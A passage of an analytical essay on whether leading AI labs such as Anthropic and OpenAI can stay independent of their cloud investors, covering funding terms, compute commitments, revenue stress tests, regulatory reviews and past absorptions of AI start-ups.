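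The conditions on Amazon's and Google's further funding matter more to Anthropic's independence than the size of their stakes. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Amazon's $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. Google can defer some of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would need it most. Anthropic has beaten those targets so far.

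Amazon has also protected itself as a lender. Anthropic owes it $6.2 billion on older, interest-free notes. When the notes fall due, Amazon can deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. If those agreements include sales of Claude, Amazon could collect the debt from what customers pay for Claude.

### Sales through the cloud companies

A business that already buys computing from Amazon can add Claude to the same account. Amazon bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in this way grew rapidly for years but has started to fall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) puts the share at 44% for the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% in the same months of 2025, so Anthropic's direct sales are now growing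 slightly faster than its sales through the three companies.

Cloud companies seem to charge Anthropic high fees for reselling Claude. Anthropic paid resellers $2.7 billion more in the first half of 2026, presumably compared with a year earlier. Its sales through them rose by roughly $6.6 billion over that period, if their share of revenue was about the same as in the nine-month figures. The cloud companies would then have kept around 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales. Some of this may pay for the servers on which they run Claude, which would make the fee for selling alone lower. The payments equal about 17% of Anthropic's total revenue, and its 85% gross margin probably doesn't account for them.

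Anthropic can't easily do without its sales through cloud companies. Many large companies have already promised to spend a certain amount with Amazon or Microsoft, and buying Claude through them can count towards it. A customer that moved to a direct contract would have to approve Anthropic as a new supplier and set aside a separate budget. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell Claude, so any of them that dropped it would risk losing customers to the other two.

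### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion when the total in Anthropic's filing was still blank. The amendment of 10 November gives a total of $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

The payments are less steep than the total suggests because they run through 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. The other $449 billion falls due from 2031 to 2045, averaging $30 billion a year. Anthropic will sign more contracts for the newer computing it will need by then, but it isn't yet bound to pay for them.

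| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
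| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after first periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Leases for Anthropic's own data centres | $125.2 billion | Five years | Not published |

If the total counts the SpaceX contracts in full, about $379 billion remains for other suppliers. These include the computing companies Nscale and Lambda, and TeraWulf, which is leasing Anthropic a campus in Kentucky for 20 years. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the filing's table of obligations omits a further purchase of Google's chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Adding that purchase would take the total above $1 trillion.

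Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the agreed minimums even if it uses less computing. If it agreed to spend $110 billion with Amazon and used only $90 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $20 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracks a narrower set of Anthropic's contracts, worth $671.5 billion, and classes $441.7 billion of that as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable.

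The contracts with SpaceX are the main exception. Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month in May and has added to the contracts since. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects this December. Anthropic could save $37 billion a year by ending the contracts. But SpaceX can end them on the same notice, and it would be most likely to do so when computing is scarce and its own lab, xAI, wants more, which is also when Anthropic could sell the most.

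Anthropic is trying to rely less on the cloud companies through a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the equipment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the chip company Broadcom may provide $42 billion of financing for the plan, more than Google and Amazon together. The plan reduces Anthropic's dependence on companies that sell rival models, but adds to its fixed payments.

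### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion by June 2026. At first it was OpenAI's only cloud supplier and the only cloud company that could sell OpenAI's models. The companies have loosened the arrangement several times since.

In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its position as sole supplier in return for a right of first refusal, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it any new computing contract before going elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the two companies rewrote their contract:

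- *Stake.* Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, then worth $135 billion. OpenAI has since sold many new shares, which reduces that percentage.
- *Technology.* Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI).
- *Revenue share.* OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%, until a panel of experts confirmed that it had reached AGI.
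- *Computing.* OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

Azure was still the only cloud through which outside developers could buy direct access to OpenAI's models, which led to the dispute over OpenAI's Frontier system and Amazon in early 2026. In April, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract again so that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). The revenue share now has a total cap and ends in 2030 whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI.

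OpenAI still pays Microsoft about as much as it earns, or more. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. That share, around $17 billion, was more than the $13.1 billion OpenAI earned. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion, so its customers' payments would have just covered Microsoft's bill, leaving investors to fund staff, research and all other suppliers.

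OpenAI doesn't pay Microsoft immediately, which in practice makes Microsoft one of its largest lenders. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion, about a quarter of what Microsoft had earned from it over the previous year.

### OpenAI's other suppliers

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts signed by OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Subtracting Anthropic's minimum from AIStockWire's figure for Amazon's contracts with both labs leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. Other suppliers account for the remaining $42 billion, roughly, of OpenAI's total. These are estimates from announcements and suppliers' accounts. Most of the exit terms are unknown, so it is impossible to say how much of the $730 billion is as firm as Anthropic's minimums.

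OpenAI expects to need most of this computing soon. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reports that in July OpenAI raised its forecast of spending on computing up to 2030 by a quarter. Anthropic's contracts require it to spend about $450 billion over nearly the same period, and it has more revenue than OpenAI.

Several of the suppliers are also investors. Amazon has completed a $50 billion investment that gives it roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. The investment equals more than a third of what OpenAI has agreed to spend with Amazon, which makes the deal more circular than Amazon's deal with Anthropic. Nvidia signed a letter of intent in 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed its chips. Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of shares, according to Tech Times'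 *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

In October 2025 the chip company AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. In effect, AMD is offering a discount without spending cash, and OpenAI can sell the shares to help pay for the chips. OpenAI also rents AMD chips from smaller companies. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a six-year contract for 457 megawatts, about the output of a mid-sized power station.

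Oracle has taken the largest risk on OpenAI, because it has to borrow and build before OpenAI pays. After raising $20 billion in November, Oracle said the OpenAI contract was fully funded (*Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, Dina, 2026). That funding means Oracle can build the data centres, but it doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will be able to pay for them over the life of the contract.

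### If revenue falls 30% short

Labs buy computing power years ahead but charge customers by the token. Anthropic's customers have committed to spend $13.8 billion, only a fifth of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in the year to September 2027. According to Kahn, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

The table below shows what would happen if revenue fell short of the plan, which starts with Citizens' forecast of $137 billion for 2027 and grows 30% a year. Computing costs follow the published timetable, at about $80 billion in 2027 and $118 billion a year after that. Resellers take 17% of revenue. Staff and other costs start at $20 billion and rise by $5 billion a year, except in the last column, where they stay flat.

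| In $ billions | Plan | Revenue 30% below plan | Revenue stuck at $96 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | +14 | −20 | −20 |
| 2028 | +5 | −39 | −58 |
| 2029 | +45 | −14 | −58 |
| 2030 | +97 | +22 | −58 |

In 2027, a 30% shortfall reduces Anthropic's revenue by $41 billion. Anthropic saves $7 billion in resellers' fees but nothing on computing, so a $14 billion surplus becomes a $20 billion deficit. If its computing bill also fell by 30%, Anthropic would still have a $4 billion surplus.

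With about $250 billion in cash, Anthropic could survive both cases. The first would use up $73 billion by the end of 2029, and the second $194 billion by the end of 2030. The payments Anthropic has signed for so far drop sharply after 2030. Ending the SpaceX contracts would remove almost all of the 2028 deficit in the first case, if the timetable includes them in full. Anthropic might not need that capacity, since it would have fewer customers to serve.

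This tests whether Anthropic could pay its bills, leaving out taxes, spending on buildings and chips, and any new contracts. A lab that ordered no more computing for four years would probably fall behind its rivals and lose more customers. But the result suggests that the existing contracts alone are unlikely to force a sale before 2030. Amodei has said Anthropic plans its commitments around a bad outcome, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, and these figures are consistent with that.

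OpenAI has much less room for a revenue shortfall. It expected to use $57 billion of cash in 2027. If that forecast assumes revenue of, say, $80 billion, a 30% shortfall would cut revenue by $24 billion and payments to Microsoft by about $5 billion. OpenAI would then use $76 billion of cash, slightly more than it held in March, and would have to find new investors or persuade its suppliers to wait for payment.

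### What the regulators found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had received shares, rights to part of the labs' revenue and, in some cases, the right to be consulted or to get exclusive terms. The labs had to spend much of the investment on computing from their partners. Some agreements also gave the partners sensitive technical and financial information that other companies couldn't get.

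The staff warned that the partnerships could leave other AI developers short of computing and engineers, make it harder for the labs to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies an unfair advantage in information. The report described how the deals worked and their possible effects, but it didn't find that any company had broken the law, and it ordered no changes. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when the report came out, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

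Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the partnerships counted as mergers. It can review a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another and the business is large enough in Britain.

| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024, no review | Anthropic's British sales were below £70 million, and the companies' combined share of the market was too small |
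| Google and Anthropic | November 2024, no review | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025, no review | Microsoft had material influence already and had not moved from that to control |

None of these decisions was a finding that a partnership was good for competition. The Amazon decision rested on Anthropic's British revenue being below the threshold for review, which is almost certainly no longer true. If even 1% of Anthropic's revenue comes from Britain, that is now more than $600 million a year, well above the present threshold of £100 million. If Amazon bought more shares, the purchase might therefore qualify for a review if it brought material influence, though Amazon's lack of votes makes that harder to show. The Microsoft decision is the most useful evidence on independence. After more than a year of inquiry, an authority with access to the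 private contracts concluded that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's commercial decisions but did not control them.

### Partly absorbed, or able to bargain

These figures partly support Siegler's view that large technology companies are already absorbing the labs. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, help sell nearly half its output and can see its prices. Anthropic also depends on Google for technology that it can't quickly replace. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, reports that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments involve Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. That is more than three times the minimum it has committed to Google's cloud business, because other companies will supply some of the TPUs.

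However, a partly absorbed company should find it hard to act against its owner's interests, and both labs have repeatedly acted against their cloud investors' interests. OpenAI started with one supplier, Microsoft, which was also its main investor and exclusive reseller. Seven years later it buys from Oracle, Amazon and others, and sells wherever it likes. Microsoft negotiated something in return for each right it gave up, such as the $250 billion Azure contract, but an owner in control wouldn't have needed to negotiate. Anthropic took money from Amazon and Google, then also signed deals with Microsoft and SpaceX.

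The labs can do this partly because their suppliers compete. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and Anthropic spent years building software that assigns jobs among them. OpenAI plans to buy TPUs too, and Oracle has become the first large cloud company apart from Google to rent them out. A lab can therefore use one supplier's offer to get a better price from another.

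The suppliers also need the labs. OpenAI provided about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue in the third quarter and, by an estimate in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026), around 70% of its AI revenue. Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19% of the orders that Amazon's cloud business had on its books in September. Smaller suppliers are even more exposed. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Oracle's shares fell 6% and those of the computing company CoreWeave 8% when the Financial Times reported on 8 October that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had thought. Nscale has signed contracts with the labs worth more than 3,000 times its yearly revenue, so it may be unable to deliver what it has promised.

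Cloud companies' need for the labs' business gives the labs less bargaining power when computing is scarce. Anthropic paid high prices for short-term capacity in the third quarter, probably because suppliers had plenty of other customers. If demand is weak when the data centres now under construction open, the labs will have the advantage.

When a lab can't pay its full bill, the cloud company's best response depends on what others would pay for the capacity. Suppose a lab owes $20 billion a year and can find only $14 billion. The cloud company does better to accept the $14 billion if it could rent the capacity to others for only $12 billion, but should cut the lab off if others would pay $17 billion. Suppliers are therefore more likely to be patient with a lab that gets into trouble during a general slump than with one that fails alone in a strong market. Even a patient supplier will want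 something in return for the missing $6 billion, and a lab without cash can offer only shares, exclusive rights or a larger role in selling its models. Several such deals could give a cloud company much of an owner's influence without a takeover bid.

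## How AI companies have been absorbed so far

Large technology companies have taken over many smaller AI developers since 2014. Few of the biggest recent deals were ordinary purchases. More often, the buyer licensed a start-up's technology and hired its best people, leaving a much smaller company under the same name. Of today's leading American labs, only xAI has joined a larger company since ChatGPT appeared, and Elon Musk controlled both companies.

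### Google buys DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Facebook had held talks with DeepMind the year before. DeepMind had almost nothing to sell, so it needed someone to pay for its scientists and computing for many years. After the sale, it kept its name, its London base and much of the control over its research.

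DeepMind's founders sought further protections before the sale to Google. The two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which was supposed to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. 9to5Google, citing the magazine 1843, adds that an ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. Nobody outside the companies knew who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members.

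DeepMind's managers later asked for legal independence as well. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company called off the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

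By then DeepMind had little bargaining power. It had lost £477 million in 2019, and Google had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. To become independent, DeepMind would have needed another backer on that scale, or Google would have had to keep funding it while giving up control. The founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company, when Facebook was also interested in buying it.

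DeepMind never got legal autonomy from Google, but it did gain influence there. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined group. He now runs most of Google's AI research.

### Paying for a licence and hiring the staff

Since 2024, large companies have often made licence-and-hire deals, in which they license a start-up's technology and hire its leading staff without buying the company.

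| Start-up and larger company | Date | Reported payment | What moved | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff | The Pi chatbot and a new business selling AI to companies |
| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | $330 million | The chief executive and about two thirds of the staff | A small team and its software for automating office work |
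| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 researchers | The chatbot app and about 100 staff |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive and about 40 staff | The programming tool, its customers and most of the staff |
| Groq, Nvidia | December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder and most of the staff | A business renting out computing on Groq's chips |
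| Poolside, Nvidia | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for shares | Job offers to 109 staff | The founders and a company with new plans |

The payment goes to the start-up, which passes most of it on to its shareholders. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that Poolside, which trained models for programming, told its investors it would distribute the $6 billion by the end of 2027. Investors put $500 million into Poolside in 2024 at a valuation of $3 billion, which bought them a sixth of the company if the valuation included their money. If their stake hasn't been diluted since and all shareholders are paid the same amount per share, they will receive $1 billion, twice what they invested, and keep their shares.

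Those shares are harder to value. Nvidia bought its Poolside shares at a price that valued the company at $12 billion before the new investment, although Poolside had just licensed out its main technology and was losing most of its engineers. The example of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, suggests that such a company may be worth much less. Nvidia paid $20 billion for Groq's technology and people, and eight months later investors valued what was left at $3.5 billion.

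The larger company can also avoid or delay a merger review. It usually has to notify American regulators before buying a sizeable company, but a non-exclusive licence to a start-up's technology often falls outside that rule. Regulators can still investigate afterwards. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, then allowed it. Inflection's staff had been at Microsoft for almost six months by then, so a decision to block the deal would have been hard to enforce.

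Poolside insisted in a letter to investors that its deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", the industry's word for buying a company to get its staff. Some American lawmakers disagree, complaining that deals like Groq's are a way around merger review, as 杨 notes in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*. Poolside's founders did stay, which supports its description a little, but Nvidia made offers to nearly all the people who could build a model.

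### Why start-ups accepted

Inflection's chatbot had about a million daily users but hardly any revenue. Adept said that continuing its original plan would have required it to focus much of its attention on raising money for new models. Both companies needed a lot of computing power and lacked the revenue to pay for it. Character.AI had many more users, but few of them paid. One of its founders, Noam Shazeer, had spent most of his career at Google.

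Windsurf had a better business, with sales of about $82 million a year, but depended on other labs' models. OpenAI agreed to buy it for $3 billion in 2025. When the planned purchase was reported, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude because it didn't want to supply a company OpenAI was about to own. The purchase then fell through, reportedly because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given Microsoft rights to Windsurf's technology. Google made its deal the same day, and three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf for a reported $250 million.

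Groq wasn't in obvious trouble. Investors had valued it at $6.9 billion three months before Nvidia paid almost three times as much. A start-up may accept a high offer even if it could survive alone, so a list of absorbed companies overstates how many could not.

Poolside is the clearest case of a lab that couldn't raise enough money for computing power. At the end of 2025, it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips due to start running in January. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster, according to a founders' letter quoted in the AI newsletter Latent Space. FT中文网's *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through* reports that potential investors doubted Poolside could train models as sophisticated as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

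Poolside's founders still believe that 10,000 to 20,000 GB300 chips could produce a model that rivals today's best. They think next year's best models will need a cluster more than ten times as large, and that money alone won't secure one because data-centre space is also scarce. This supports the first premise of the absorption argument, that each generation costs more, though founders explaining to investors why they gave up have a reason to stress it. It also suggests that investors' doubt can be enough to keep a lab from staying independent, because Poolside couldn't show what it could do with 40,000 chips without first persuading investors to pay for them.

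Other buyers in 2026 wanted tools for building or using models rather than a rival lab. In August Google proposed to pay $1.5 billion for the technology and staff of Mechanize, which makes simulated workplaces for training AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal*). In November Meta bought Conductor, an app that runs several programming agents at once, for its Superintelligence Labs (Dina 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*). Small companies can evidently still be bought in the ordinary way.

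### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares and labels data for training models. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI lab and took several colleagues with him. Most of the money went to Scale's existing shareholders, much as the fee does in a licence-and-hire deal.

Scale had sold about $870 million of services in 2024 and wasn't short of computing power, since it didn't train frontier models. But its customers included Meta's rivals, who didn't want to show their work to a company half owned by Meta. Google, which had planned to spend around $200 million with Scale in 2025, began moving the work elsewhere, and OpenAI wound down its contracts too. A month after the deal, Scale cut 14% of its staff.

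Meta had no votes at Scale, yet customers reacted as if it had bought the company. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but its customers haven't reacted that way, probably because neither investor holds close to half, each limits the other's influence, and Anthropic's founders stayed. A large stake seems to hurt a company most when its chief executive leaves to join the investor.

### xAI, X and SpaceX

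Musk founded xAI in 2023 and gave up its independence in two steps. The first was in March 2025, when xAI merged with X, formerly Twitter, in an all-stock deal. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts. xAI gained a place to distribute its Grok models and a stream of posts to train them on, and X's investors got shares in a more promising business.

In February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined company, again with shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the merged company. xAI reportedly used up about $1 billion a month in 2025. It could still raise money privately, and had raised $20 billion in January, but SpaceX gave it access to more. Four months after the merger, SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares to the public and could spend that money on AI.

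SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, and capital spending of $16.44 billion (EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*). It spent more than $2 on data centres and equipment for each dollar of revenue, before running costs. In *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, Gerut (2026) attributes the growth to computing leases, Grok, the purchase of the programming tool Cursor, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. AI now brings in more revenue than Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

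Much of that AI revenue comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which probably paid at least $3.75 billion in the third quarter, or about half the total, based on its monthly rate in May. Once SpaceX has delivered everything Anthropic has ordered, the payments will reach $9.3 billion a quarter, more than SpaceX's entire AI business took in during the third quarter.

Shareholders cover most of the rest. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to regulators, lists $51.3 billion in cash on 30 September, up from $24.7 billion at the start of the year. The listing alone raised $75 billion, so SpaceX must have put about $48 billion more into spending, investments and debt repayment than it received from customers and lenders. Investors had noticed the spending by August, when SpaceX's shares fell 8% after its first results as a public company, which included $18 billion of capital spending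 (SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed*).

The argument that AI labs will be absorbed depends on a parent company paying for AI out of the steady profits of an older business, as Google does. xAI benefited from joining SpaceX mainly because the public wanted to buy shares in a rocket and satellite company. Anthropic, which has no such business, later raised more than SpaceX had. xAI might have managed to list on its own, but its revenue was far lower than Anthropic's, so it would surely have raised less.

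According to the quarterly report, SpaceX is evaluating a combination with Tesla, Musk's car company. Whether or not they combine, xAI's history is weak evidence about labs that don't share an owner with a platform company, because nobody had to outbid a rival or persuade a reluctant founder.

### Character.AI after Google

Character.AI offered chatbots that played characters. It raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in 2023, and Google's payment in 2024 gave its investors a large return. Afterward, the company still had millions of users, but its founders had left. It also stopped training its own large models and built on other developers' open models instead, which probably lowered its costs.

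That wasn't enough, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Families had sued over the deaths of teenagers who used the app, and the company settled those cases earlier that year. But it also told the court that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

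Koebler sees the bankruptcy as the start of a wider collapse, and PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) attributes it to computing costs that rose with every conversation. Both points apply to any chatbot with many users who don't pay, including the free version of ChatGPT, but much less to a lab whose customers pay by the token. Character.AI's users also spent hours chatting for fun. An hour of that uses as much computing as an hour of office work but is worth far less to most people.

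Character.AI's bankruptcy auction ended in early December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of just over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*). Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court hearing on both sales is scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the sales are expected to close around the end of the month (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

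Together the two bids come to about 2% of what Google paid. Lawsuits and two years of losses explain some of the fall in value, but Google had also hired the people who made the company valuable and did not need to buy the rest. No other large AI company won the platform either. A lab that fails after its researchers have left may have little that a platform company wants.

### Smaller developers that are still separate

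Several model developers have stayed independent with far less revenue than Anthropic. Mistral, based in Paris, had yearly sales of more than $400 million by early 2026, roughly what Anthropic sold every two days in the third quarter. Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025, when the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought 11% of it. In September 2026 Mistral agreed to buy Pimento, which makes advertising images with AI, in its third acquisition of the year (Dina (2026), in *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026*).

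Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses and governments, finished 2025 with about $240 million in yearly sales and was last valued that year at $7 billion. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised between $500 million and $650 million each. In 2025, Zhipu's revenue was about $100 million and MiniMax's was about $79 million, and each company lost several times its revenue. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, is still private.

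These companies have customers that a giant American platform would find harder to serve. A European ministry or a Canadian bank may want a model it can run on its own servers, from a supplier not subject to American or Chinese law. The companies' home governments would also be reluctant to see them sold abroad. Just as importantly, most of these companies spend far less on training than the leading labs because they don't try to match every new model those labs release.

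Independence at that level is a real option for a lab in trouble, but it would be painful for Anthropic or OpenAI because they would still owe for computing ordered years earlier on the assumption that they would stay at the frontier. Mistral and Cohere never made commitments on that scale. The Chinese listings also offer limited reassurance, because a company that loses several times its revenue needs to keep investors' confidence whether or not its shares are publicly traded.

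### How far Anthropic and OpenAI differ

Most of the absorbed model developers were small, earned little and couldn't pay for the computing their next model needed. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion was about 21 times the $813 million that SpaceX reports for its AI business in the same quarter of 2025, a figure that probably includes X. Anthropic also has about $250 billion in cash and more computing on order than it can use today. OpenAI is more like the absorbed companies because it still needs new investors, but it has raised more in a single round than all the licence-and-hire deals in the table cost combined.

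A lab as large as Anthropic is too big for a rival to pay the usual price of a licence-and-hire deal, but the rival could hire its researchers without involving the company or its shareholders. Nvidia's fee to Poolside works out at $55 million for each person who got an offer. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would cost $55 billion, less than 3% of Anthropic's fully diluted value at its early December share price. California, where Anthropic is based, bans most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

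In practice the rival would get less for its money, because it would have no licence to Claude and the researchers couldn't lawfully bring Anthropic's secrets with them. Many researchers also hold Anthropic shares whose value a new employer would have to match. That costs less when the share price has collapsed, so hiring on this scale is most dangerous to a lab that is already in trouble.

OpenAI came close to losing nearly all its staff in November 2023. After its board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have completed a licence-and-hire deal by paying only their salaries. The board gave way within days and Altman returned.

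Absorbing OpenAI this way would be harder now, because it has thousands of employees, many with valuable shares, and sells through several cloud companies. But Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so if OpenAI ran short of money, Microsoft could hire its researchers and keep using the models they had built. Amazon or Google would need to negotiate for the technology.

Founders' wishes mattered in almost every case. Shazeer wanted to return to Google, Wang wanted to run Meta's lab, and Musk was moving xAI between companies he controlled. Anthropic's founders, whose votes would decide a sale, left OpenAI to start their own company. This suggests that a larger lab and a generous salary wouldn't persuade them to sell while Anthropic can pay its bills.

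## Earlier technology companies that were bought or stayed independent

Most AI deals are less than three years old, so it is too early to know how they turned out. We can see more of what happened to older technology companies, and there are enough of them to count how many were bought and how many stayed independent.

### Base rates

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and make their money when a company lists on a stock exchange or another company buys it. *The Great Startup Sellout and the Rise of Oligopoly*, by Ederer and Pellegrino, compares how often each happened from 1985 to 2019. Listings greatly outnumbered sales in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 2019 there were just over 100 listings and more than 900 sales.

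Many start-ups neither go public nor get bought. According to *Picking Winners* (2017), only a few per cent of American start-ups go public, while up to 21% find a buyer, depending on when they began. Sales typically come after about three years and public listings after about six. Start-ups that get past their third major funding round are more likely to go public than to be bought.

Anthropic and OpenAI passed that stage years ago, so the nine-in-ten figure mostly describes much smaller companies. *Startups and Stanford University* (2017) found that start-ups linked to the university sold for $173 million on average, where the price was known.

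A listed company can still lose its independence. *The U.S. Listing Gap* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2015) found that the number of companies listed in the United States fell from 8,025 in 1996 to 4,101 in 2012. Of the 8,327 companies that left the stock market from 1997 to 2012, 4,957 left through a merger. An average of 5.64% of listed companies left this way each year, up from 3.92% between 1975 and 1996.

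At the later rates, about 375 of every 1,000 listed companies would disappear through mergers within ten years. About 255 more would leave the market for other reasons, mostly because they no longer met the exchange's requirements, and 370 would still be listed. At the earlier rates, mergers would remove about 285. The Stanford companies had a similar history. Of the 481 that had ever listed, buyers had acquired 279 by 2017, and only 148 were still public.

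These rates give a tiny software company the same weight as Microsoft. Equitable Growth's *What explains the decline in U.S. public corporations?* points out that the buyers were mostly other listed companies, and those buyers could only buy what they could afford. Because the rates come mainly from small companies, they probably overstate the risk that a company worth more than $1 trillion will be bought.

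### Netscape and Google

Netscape sold Navigator, the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s. Microsoft responded by spending more than $100 million a year on its own browser, Internet Explorer, which it included in Windows at no extra charge. Microsoft also rewarded internet providers for favouring Internet Explorer.

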